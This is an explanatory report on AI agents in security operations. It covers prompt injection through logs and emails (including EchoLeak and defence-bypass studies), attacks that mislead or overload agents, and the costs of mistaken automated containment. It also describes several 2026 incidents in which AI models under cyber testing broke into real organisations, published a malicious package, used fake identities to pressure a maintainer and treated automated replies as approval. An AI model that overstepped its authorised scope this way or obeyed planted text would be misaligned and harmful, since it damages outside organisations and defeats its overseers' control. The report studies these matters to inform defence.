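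An attacker could exploit the same weakness by getting the agent to return a false "benign" verdict that the analyst then accepts. Nobody planned the wrong verdicts in the university SOC, and Bono planted his at random, so in neither case did an attacker choose them.

Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle several of these questions. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. The researchers would vary whether the model gave its reasoning, its sources or a confidence score. To detect the problem that Bono found, the experiment would need to include many wrong "benign" verdicts and run long enough for the analysts to get used to the model being right.

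## How can an attacker exploit a team's trust in its agent?

Most automated systems make mistakes because of bad luck, poor data or poor design, but in security an attacker can also look for an agent's mistakes and cause them on purpose. Suppose an agent judges 10,000 ordinary events and gets 99% of them right. An attacker then sends 20 events of a kind that always deceives it. The agent's accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 98.8%. If the team rechecks 100 events at random, it has about an 18% chance of checking at least one of the 20.

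An agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker who has studied it, although a team can use that figure to estimate how much routine work the agent will get right. The attacker may not need access to the team's own agent, because they can practise on a copy if the vendor sells the same product to anyone or the model behind it is public.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

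Attackers can easily deliver a prompt injection to a security agent because the agent has to read what they write. Web servers record the address each visitor requests, and login systems record the usernames people try. An outsider can put text in these fields without breaking in, and the logging software stores it as evidence. Outsiders can do the same through emails and support tickets.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested whether text planted in logs could mislead GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. They generated artificial logs in which 120 of every 200 entries showed an attack, and planted the text in those entries. The model had to label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never made it label an attack benign, but text falsely claiming to come from someone senior in the security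 team did so for 68% of the attacks. Text that imitated the formatting around the log damaged the summaries most.

Pandey and Bhujang report that their strongest defence cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes methods that hardly ever worked, which a sensible attacker would drop. The table gives the rate for whichever of the four methods did best:

| Task | No defence | Log text marked as untrusted | Marked, and suspicious phrases removed | Marked, and answers limited to set forms |
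|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling an entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Writing a summary | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommending a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

The misleading summaries are the most worrying result. With no defence in place, they left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but almost never called it benign outright. Software that looked for false "benign" labels would have missed nearly all of them.

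The model in this test could not search other logs or act on a network. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave those abilities to four larger models in a simulation: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Each handled 40 incidents and could isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts. Barnes counted an injection as successful when an agent acted on a detail, such as a machine's name, that appeared only in the planted text. Text written to fit the incident succeeded in 15–25% of cases, depending on the model, while obvious commands succeeded in 0–7%. Newer models were on sale by late 2026, so these rates describe an earlier generation.

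### EchoLeak, a flaw in a deployed assistant

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-documented injection flaw in a product that many companies used. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an outsider could send an employee an email containing disguised instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, the instructions could make it leak confidential information to the sender without the employee clicking on anything.

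The email got past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch injections. It also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would have had no sign that an outsider had influenced the answer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The description is fair in that the product was real, but the known attack was a researchers' demonstration. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

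The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own monitoring might not have recorded anything. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August, again with no known victims.

An agent that sorts reported emails has much the same exposure as Copilot, an office assistant, since it reads outsiders' text and may be able to search internal records. Making the agent read-only does not necessarily stop a leak, because looking something up on an outside service sends information to that service.

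### Defences against an attacker who knows them

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that attacks tailored to each defence could defeat 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, with success rates above 90% for most of them.

Models have become more resistant to some injection attacks since the early work. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from older published results, and it predicted that blunt commands would hide 92% of attacks when the model had no defence. With the real model, the same commands hid none. Testing has also become stricter. *PIPETTE* (2026), a November paper on defending agents, assumes that the attacker knows how the agent and its defence work and can try repeatedly.

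Such attacks can take hundreds of attempts per task, according to the paper. Against a live SOC, that many failures might attract attention, and the attacker usually can't see the agent's verdict. The attacker learns more from an agent that takes action, because losing a connection shows that something has detected it. An attacker who practises on a copy of the agent can see its verdicts without alerting the SOC.

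In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail, which is software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. They used 200 adversarial log entries and 1,000 harmless ones. The model alone recognised 25% of the adversarial entries. With the guardrail, it caught 94.5% and blocked only one harmless entry.

Those are good results against a fixed set of entries, but eleven got through, and an attacker needs only one that works repeatedly. Most of the set came from published collections of harmful requests, which were not written to mislead a SOC's agent. Nobody rewrote the entries that failed and tried again, as a determined attacker would.

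The guardrail also raised the median processing time on the test machine from 0.31 seconds to about 14 seconds, roughly half the 27 seconds that CrowdStrike's fastest intruder took to move to another system. Koutidis and colleagues rule out using the guardrail for immediate control.

Blocking can also help an attacker. When this guardrail rejects an entry, the agent never receives it. An attacker who wants an alert ignored could therefore include text that the guardrail is sure to block. The team can prevent this by sending every blocked entry to a person, though this makes the review queue longer.

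### False evidence and missing evidence

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Using only the public side of each application, they caused errors whose log entries contained a false explanation and a harmful "repair", such as installing software from an untrusted source or going back to a version with known security flaws.

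The agents chose the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials on three test applications. The more careful of the two agent designs, running on the newer of the two OpenAI models tested, still failed 82% of the time. The researchers tried ten standard prompt injections in the set-up where their own method had worked best, and none succeeded. The agents often recognised an order as an attack, but they treated a false explanation as a clue.

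These agents repaired faults rather than hunting intruders, and their models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were old by late 2026. The 90% figure also counts the agents' proposals, which a person might have refused. But the agents made refusal less likely by adding true details to the false story, such as the exact version of the server software, which a reviewer could have checked and found correct.

Pasquini and colleagues propose removing user-supplied text from the logs before the agent reads them. This suits IT repair, where such text seldom helps to explain a fault. A security team can do this less freely, because the malicious text in a web request may be the only evidence of the attack.

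Intruders can also delete logs or stay on machines that nobody monitors. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much agents overlook even when nobody is deceiving them. It tested eleven models on 370 cases under seven conditions of log collection, with some records missing in many of them. On average, the agents collected enough evidence for only 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could reveal. The records cited in their reports supported 25.0% of those actions.

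An attacker can exploit a team's trust by evading its agent, without knowing anything about prompt injection. An agent that finds no sign of an intruder tends to report that there is none, and the analysts in Microsoft's trial missed more attacks when the agent had judged those attacks harmless.

### Decoys and provoked responses

An attacker can use decoys to take up the analysts' time. In the earlier example, the SOC's ten analysts had about 13 hours a day left to recheck alerts the agent had closed. If an attacker produced 80 more alerts a day that the agent could not confidently close, reviewing them would use up those 13 hours. Nobody would then be rechecking the closed alerts, and any further decoys would delay the review of real alerts.

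Decoys also reduce the share of alerts that are real. In the earlier table, 9 of about 59 alerts were real, or 15%. Another 100 decoys would cut that to under 6%. The team might respond by letting the agent close more alerts on its own, which could be what the attacker wants.

A flood of alerts reveals to the team that someone is attacking, so this method is of little use to a spy. These calculations show only how little spare time the team has for a flood to use up, and they don't measure how often attackers succeed this way against a SOC that uses an agent.

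An attacker may also want the agent to recommend action against a harmless machine, so that the organisation disrupts its own service. Koutidis and colleagues list this among an attacker's goals. In a factory, the same trick could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller. An attacker might also get a hospital's agent to cut off a supplier's server by creating convincing evidence that the server was compromised, without having to break into it.

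Fixed scripts have this weakness too. If a rule locks an account after several failed logins, anyone who knows the username can lock its owner out. An agent can be misled in more ways because it weighs many kinds of evidence, but it might also notice that the evidence doesn't fit.

An attacker can sometimes also choose when the agent acts. In their trials, Pasquini and colleagues caused enough errors to set off the alert that started the agent. An attacker could do the same on the day a company closes its accounts, when cutting off a finance server would do the most damage.

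Agents that act on little evidence are probably easier to provoke into wrong actions. In Barnes's simulation, the models took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. They looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. Barnes planted injections in every scenario, so the results don't show how many of the wrong actions the injections caused. The models may have acted too readily even without them.

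The earlier calculation, which justified isolating a server once the chance of a real attack passed about 17%, is also unreliable when an attacker is trying to provoke a response. It assumes that nobody has manipulated the defender's estimate of that chance. An attacker who can plant evidence can push the estimate above 17% whenever they want the server isolated.

### Attacks on what the overseer believes

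Most of these methods work partly by controlling what a person sees. Dykstra (2026) makes this his main argument in *Accountable partial understanding*. He says that attackers exploit the gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand, and that agents widen this gap because they act quickly and write convincing explanations of their own work.

Dykstra lists four targets:

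- **The agent's goal.** An agent told to reduce the number of alerts may suppress a noisy but important one.
- **The evidence it reads and produces.** An attacker can behave in a way that satisfies the checks the agent runs.
- **The authority people have given it.** The agent may stay within its permissions and still do something its owner never wanted.
- **The supervisor's understanding.** An attacker can act when reviewers are overloaded, or get the agent to describe malicious activity as expected.

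He accepts that calibrated trust is necessary, but argues that it is not enough when an attacker can manipulate the information people base it on. He adds that a person who sees only a summary and an "approve" button takes the blame without real control.

His paper reports no experiments, but other results support parts of it. Pandey and Bhujang's planted text made the model leave attacks out of its summaries, the agents in Pasquini and colleagues' trials made a false diagnosis more convincing, and EchoLeak's instructions hid where an answer had come from. None of these results measure whether a security analyst would have believed the output.

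The main objection is that calibrated trust, properly defined, already covers the problem because it applies to one task at a time. Judging text that an attacker wrote is a different task from judging ordinary events, so a team could trust the agent's count of affected machines while doubting its summary of a suspicious email.

That is sensible, but the team also needs to know how much to doubt the summary. The team's records show how the agent handled past events, and a test with planted text shows how it handles the deceptions the testers thought of. An attacker looks for a deception that is in neither the records nor the test. The agent's reliability on that kind of event can then fall from near-perfect to zero, while the team still trusts it as much as the old results justified. Dykstra is therefore right that calibration is not enough, although it is still a good way to decide which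 routine work to hand over.

He wants each of the agent's claims linked to evidence that a person can inspect independently, in place of general confidence in the agent. He also wants the agent's assumptions and the remaining unknowns recorded, with a named person responsible for accepting them. He suggests testing whether the team can trace every claim behind an action to evidence, and how quickly the system detects that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, for instance after a log source stops sending data.

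Evidence links would help analysts detect an answer that conceals its source, but they would help less with the false explanations in Pasquini and colleagues' trials. In those trials, the log entry was genuine but its contents were false, so an analyst who followed the link would find what the agent had described. To discover the deception, the analyst would have to ask who could have written the entry and look for a record the attacker could not have influenced. These checks take time, and Dykstra acknowledges that attackers may also target the accountability records.

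### One deception, several agents

Teams often propose a second agent to check the first. Suppose an attacker's text fools each agent in 10% of attempts. If the agents fail independently, 1% of attempts get past both, but if the same texts fool both, 10% do and the second agent only adds delay. Dykstra warns that two models with the same prompts, tools, data and incentives provide redundancy but not independent judgment.

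In the test by Koutidis and colleagues, however, a guardrail helped even though it appears to have run on the same model as the agent it protected. The model missed 150 of the 200 adversarial entries without the guardrail and only 11 with it. Giving a model a different task can therefore change what it detects. But the entries were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for text that would get past both the guardrail and the agent.

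Different models may share weaknesses too. Pasquini and colleagues designed their attack without assuming any knowledge of the model, and it succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Both models come from OpenAI, so the result is weak evidence about other companies' models. Barnes tested models from four developers, and injections that fitted the incident worked on all of them at similar rates. But he reports each model's rate separately, so it is unclear whether the same injections worked on all four.

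There is firmer evidence that organisations using the same product are exposed to the same flaws. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and EchoLeak was a flaw in the service they all used. Sharing a service also helped them, because Microsoft fixed the flaw centrally and customers had to do nothing. A company running its own agent might have avoided EchoLeak, but would have had to find and fix any flaws in that agent itself.

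Sharing what agents learn, as Britain plans to do with Cyber Shield, can also both help and harm defenders. If an attacker planted false evidence at one water company, the agents could pass on a false warning, and other companies might block a harmless supplier. The risk is lower if each organisation checks the warning against its own records before acting.

The evidence for shared failure between an acting agent and its checker is therefore indirect. A SOC can measure shared failure in its own pair by running the same planted texts through both and counting how many get past each one and how many get past both. If 10% get past each and nearly 10% get past both, a different kind of check would probably add more protection than another agent of the same kind. That check could be a fixed rule or a person who reads the original logs without the agent's summary.

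## What damage can a security team's own agent do with no attacker involved?

A security team's agent can cause an outage or break into a stranger's computer even when nobody has deceived it. It may make a mistake within its scope, such as isolating a healthy server, or act outside its scope on a system it was never authorised to touch. Tighter permissions can keep it off a stranger's computer, but they don't stop it from misjudging a server it is allowed to disconnect.

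### What a mistaken containment costs

When an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, an employee loses perhaps an hour of work and the help desk gets a phone call. One mistake costs little, at the £50 assumed earlier, but the total grows if the agent acts on weak alerts. If it isolated 200 laptops a month and only 15% of the alerts behind those isolations were real, 170 of the isolations would be mistakes, costing £8,500 a month.

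Disabling a payment system is far worse. Suppose a retailer takes £40,000 an hour in card payments, and its agent locks the account that the payment software uses to reach its database. Staff might need 10 minutes to notice that payments are failing, 30 to find the cause, 15 to reach someone who can overrule the agent, and 20 to restore the service and check it. In those 75 minutes, the retailer would lose or delay £50,000 in sales. Staff would then have to find the customers who paid but whose orders never went through.

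With these invented figures, unlocking the account takes seconds, and most of the loss builds up while people work out what happened. A team that has just seen a security alert may also blame an intruder and waste time looking for one. A quick way to undo the agent's action is useless until the people who run the payment system know that the agent caused the problem, so they need to see what it has done.

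Preparing for attacks also helps a security team limit the damage from its own agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC advises organisations to know who owns each connected system, and to make sure they can isolate a compromised one while keeping critical services running. A retailer with a second way to take payments could use it whether an intruder or its own agent had disabled the first.

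Nobody appears to have published a detailed account of a SOC's AI agent shutting down an important system by mistake. Perhaps few SOCs give agents that power, or perhaps those that do don't disclose the mistakes. The models in Barnes's simulation often took wrong containment actions, but he had planted misleading text in every scenario, so his results don't show how often agents make such mistakes in a real SOC.

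### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-known precedent involved conventional automation, not an AI agent. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the software that detects attacks on its customers' Windows machines. The update made the software look for 21 inputs when it received only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have and crashed. CrowdStrike's automated check for such updates was also faulty and let this one through.

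The software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch the whole machine and an intruder cannot easily switch it off. A crash there brings down the entire machine. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1% of the world's total, but some belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed kept loading the faulty file on restart and crashing again before they could download the correction. A technician often had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the drive was encrypted, the technician also needed its recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. At 15 minutes per machine, an organisation with 2,000 crashed machines would need 500 hours of work, or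 more than six working days for ten technicians.

An agent that can isolate any machine has a similar reach within one organisation. Its mistakes are usually easier to reverse, because monitoring products typically keep an isolated machine connected to their control console. Staff can restore the machine's other connections from that console, unless the agent has also locked the administrators' accounts or isolated the server that checks their logins. In that case, the team might have to go from machine to machine, as CrowdStrike's customers did.

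An agent could make the same error on many machines, even though it judges each case rather than sending the same file to everyone, as CrowdStrike did. If it mistakes a new version of some accounting software for malware, it will probably reach the same verdict on every machine with that version installed.

### Three AI companies and one testing firm

Cases of agents acting outside their scope are much better documented publicly. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during security tests meant to target fictional ones. The security firm Irregular built or ran the tests in all three cases.

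Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated machine and find hidden information. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where the model could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew.

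The damage differed between the incidents:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** took credentials from one organisation and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's infrastructure.
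- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic considers this more an operational failure than a failure of the models' training in how to behave. The false statement about internet access supports that view, because it gave the models reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. The statement explains less about Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. The research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

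Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It began on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day, although the earliest dated from April. It could initially reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how often an agent with an open connection goes too far, because it is unclear how many of those runs had one.

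noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the review also missed a fourth incident, which came to light in August while Anthropic was gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic, a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Even a company that keeps full records of its agents can struggle to establish afterwards what they did.

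Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had accidentally given the model internet access. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the other company's internal systems, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. If that is right, the company had to find and reverse those changes as well as close the route the model had used to get in.

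Google's case happened in May but became public only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Gemini was looking for information from a fictional company and got into protected systems at three real ones. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that one of them shared the fictional company's name. Irregular told Google at the end of July, about two months after the event, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*.

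Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), it also told reporters that it had not needed to disclose the matter because its safety mechanisms had worked. That is a generous reading because, although stopping limited the damage, the model had already entered other people's systems, and Google did not learn of it for two months.

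Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left the internet open in the Anthropic and Meta cases, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to reach it. Some headlines, such as TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, suggest instead that the models forced their way out of the tests. (A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running software safely.) Irregular said Google's case had the same cause as the other companies' cases. A simple connection test beforehand would probably have revealed an open route, but it would not have revealed an unknown flaw.

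After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised its clients that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More announcements had followed by late September, but Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same testing firm, so the announcements are weaker evidence of a pattern than their number suggests. They do show how one supplier's error can affect several customers who each believe somebody has checked.

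### The UK institute's own incident

AISI had a similar problem while testing models for the British government, without Irregular's involvement. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

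AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and actions. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. This mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed.

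Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, which made similar behaviour in later runs more likely.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring then noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test. It found out far sooner than the AI companies did:

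| Test | Who set the limits | What let the agent out | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic wrote the prompt, Irregular built the environment | Internet left open by mistake | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | Three months or more for the earliest case |
| Meta | Irregular, as Meta's tester | Internet left open by mistake | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | Irregular, as Google's tester | Internet left open by mistake | Irregular informed Google | About two months |
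| AISI | AISI | Internet opened on purpose, with no rules for its use | AISI's security monitoring | Up to three days |

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

After this incident, AISI tested whether newer models would do the same thing in a simulation, where they could not harm anyone. It again switched off the classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

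AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the agent to a list of local systems. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's view that stating the scope clearly in the prompt would probably have prevented its own incidents, although the models are different and the new instructions may have made attacks rarer.

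GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A SOC could easily create the same problem by having a script answer an agent's overnight requests so that work can continue. The record would then show an approval that no person gave.

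The main weakness of the test is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It may have been bolder because nothing seemed real, or more careful because the situation looked like an evaluation. The same doubt applies to AISI's July incident. According to the technical report quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people.

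In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks, complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings.

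Both sets of results can be true, because a model may respect limits in one kind of task and exceed them in another. How much a 0% failure rate rules out also depends on the number of tests. If a model has no failures in 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI states that seeing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A team choosing a model should therefore give most weight to tests that resemble its own work.

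### What carries over to ordinary use

Ordinary customers get these models in a different condition from the one AISI and the AI companies tested. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The agents were also told to break into something. An agent that sorts phishing reports has no such goal and may have no tools for attacking anyone, so these incidents are weak evidence of how it would behave.

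They are much more relevant to agents that test an organisation's defences by attacking them. Such an agent usually works unattended for long periods, and it may need weaker safeguards because filters that block attack commands would also block the test. According to noze, each agent in Anthropic's incidents actively worked for 10 to 34 hours. A security team that runs such an agent works under conditions closer to AISI's than to an ordinary customer's.

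AISI thinks models become more inclined to break rules when they cannot complete a task by permitted means, which could happen when an agent tests a well-defended client. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes took an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A written scope is not an enforced one

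When an organisation hires human penetration testers, the contract lists the systems they may attack. The testers know they could be fired or prosecuted for going further. An agent faces no such consequences, so a list of systems in its prompt is only an instruction, which it may misread or override. The list is enforced when something outside the agent, such as a firewall, blocks connections to all other systems.

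Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test its appointment website with an agent. The contract covers the website but not the supplier's server that sends appointment reminders. If the agent gets stuck on the website and can reach that server, it could move on to the server, and the contract would not prevent it. The supplier never agreed to the test, and its security team would see an intrusion.

Before the test, the hospital should ask the firm to show that the agent's machine cannot reach the supplier's server, rather than accept a statement that the server is out of scope. Anthropic and Irregular each had a similar understanding, and it was wrong. A single device can open a route. Help Net Security reports that one misconfigured router caused the set-up error in AISI's Zero Energy range.

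Someone also has to watch the test while it runs. The hospital's own SOC may struggle to do this if it has agreed to ignore the tester's traffic. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face intrusion, when they traced suspicious scanning to an authorised test and let it continue. Even when an alert comes from a known test, someone still needs to check what the agent is accessing.

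The contract should also say who keeps the agent's records, who reviews them, and how soon the firm must notify the hospital and any outside party the agent has reached. In Anthropic's case, two of the victims learned of the intrusion only when Anthropic contacted them, and by then the intruder's credentials may have been usable for months.

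## Can people take over when the agent fails or is withdrawn?

When an agent breaks down during an attack, or its supplier switches off the model behind it, the security team has to do the work itself. Automation can leave people less able to do that work, as Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

In Bainbridge's argument, designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Stepping in takes more skill than ordinary operation, because a failing plant behaves in unusual ways. But people lose skills they don't use, struggle to recall knowledge they seldom need, and learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing what happens. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge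 reported a concern that the plants depended on those skills, which the next generation of operators would not have.

Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and reports no measurements of its own. Part of it concerns physical control, such as the timing of an adjustment, which has little counterpart in a SOC, but her points about diagnosing faults apply more directly. She notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice from their normal work. A SOC may have thousands of alerts a day, so its analysts can get more practice than operators of a plant that hardly ever fails, but only if the agent leaves them some alerts to investigate from start to finish.

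### Triage is also how analysts learn

New analysts usually start with triage. The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied had 10 to 20 student analysts, who each worked there for one to two years, and it trained them as well as defending the university's network. By working through ordinary tickets, they learned things that no log contains, such as which odd-looking traffic was normal on that network. On 12 of the 108 tickets in the study, the agent's searches found nothing, and the analysts filled in details such as the device or its user by hand. They had all spent at least six months in the SOC before they got the agent, and a newcomer who started with it might not know where to look for those details.

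*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) predicts that if AI does all the basic scanning, triage and log analysis, the industry will destroy the "training-grounds" for its future experts. The medical studies it cites concern a separate risk, that people who rely on AI become worse at working without it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that people can lose the ability to oversee a task as well as the ability to do it. Its example is a project manager who approves an AI's technical design because it meets the budget and the deadline, but who lacks the training to judge whether it is secure. Similarly, a shift leader who has never searched the logs could approve an agent's report without being able to judge whether it is correct.

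Some security companies already divide the work as Bainbridge described. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, which monitors more than 60,000 customers' systems, told PCQuest that software closes over half of the company's cases by itself, while unfamiliar ones may go to senior analysts. He says the saved time goes into hunting for threats and developing new ways to detect them. That would keep experienced staff in practice, but it isn't clear from this how junior analysts would become senior ones.

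Security professionals are divided over how AI affects entry-level jobs and hands-on learning. ISC2 (2026), which certifies security staff, surveyed 856 professionals who use AI at work. Of these, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff in the past year, though 53% thought it was also creating new kinds of entry-level job. 37% said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace, and 36% said it had not. These are the impressions of people who already have the skills and may not notice what newcomers no longer get to do.

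### Do skills fade?

No published study appears to have tested whether security analysts get worse at working alone after using an agent. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study.

That study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into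 cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before it arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the software may not be the cause. The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their earlier unaided rate. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection rates in the second period, both with and without the software, even if the doctors' skills had not changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of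 skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised caution about blaming AI alone.

A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, and afterwards performed about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

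The Norwegian trial is closer to the situation of a SOC that loses its agent, because the doctors used AI for a while and then worked without it. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. By a rough calculation, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen by as much as five percentage points undetected. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

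Learning with AI from the start may not be harmful either. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it.

The medical evidence is mixed, and it applies only loosely to a SOC. Analysts might lose more skill than doctors, because the doctors still examined every patient themselves when the AI was on, while an analyst with an agent may not run a single search. However, analysts can look up a search command they have forgotten, while looking things up would not help a doctor notice a polyp.

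### Taking over in the middle of an incident

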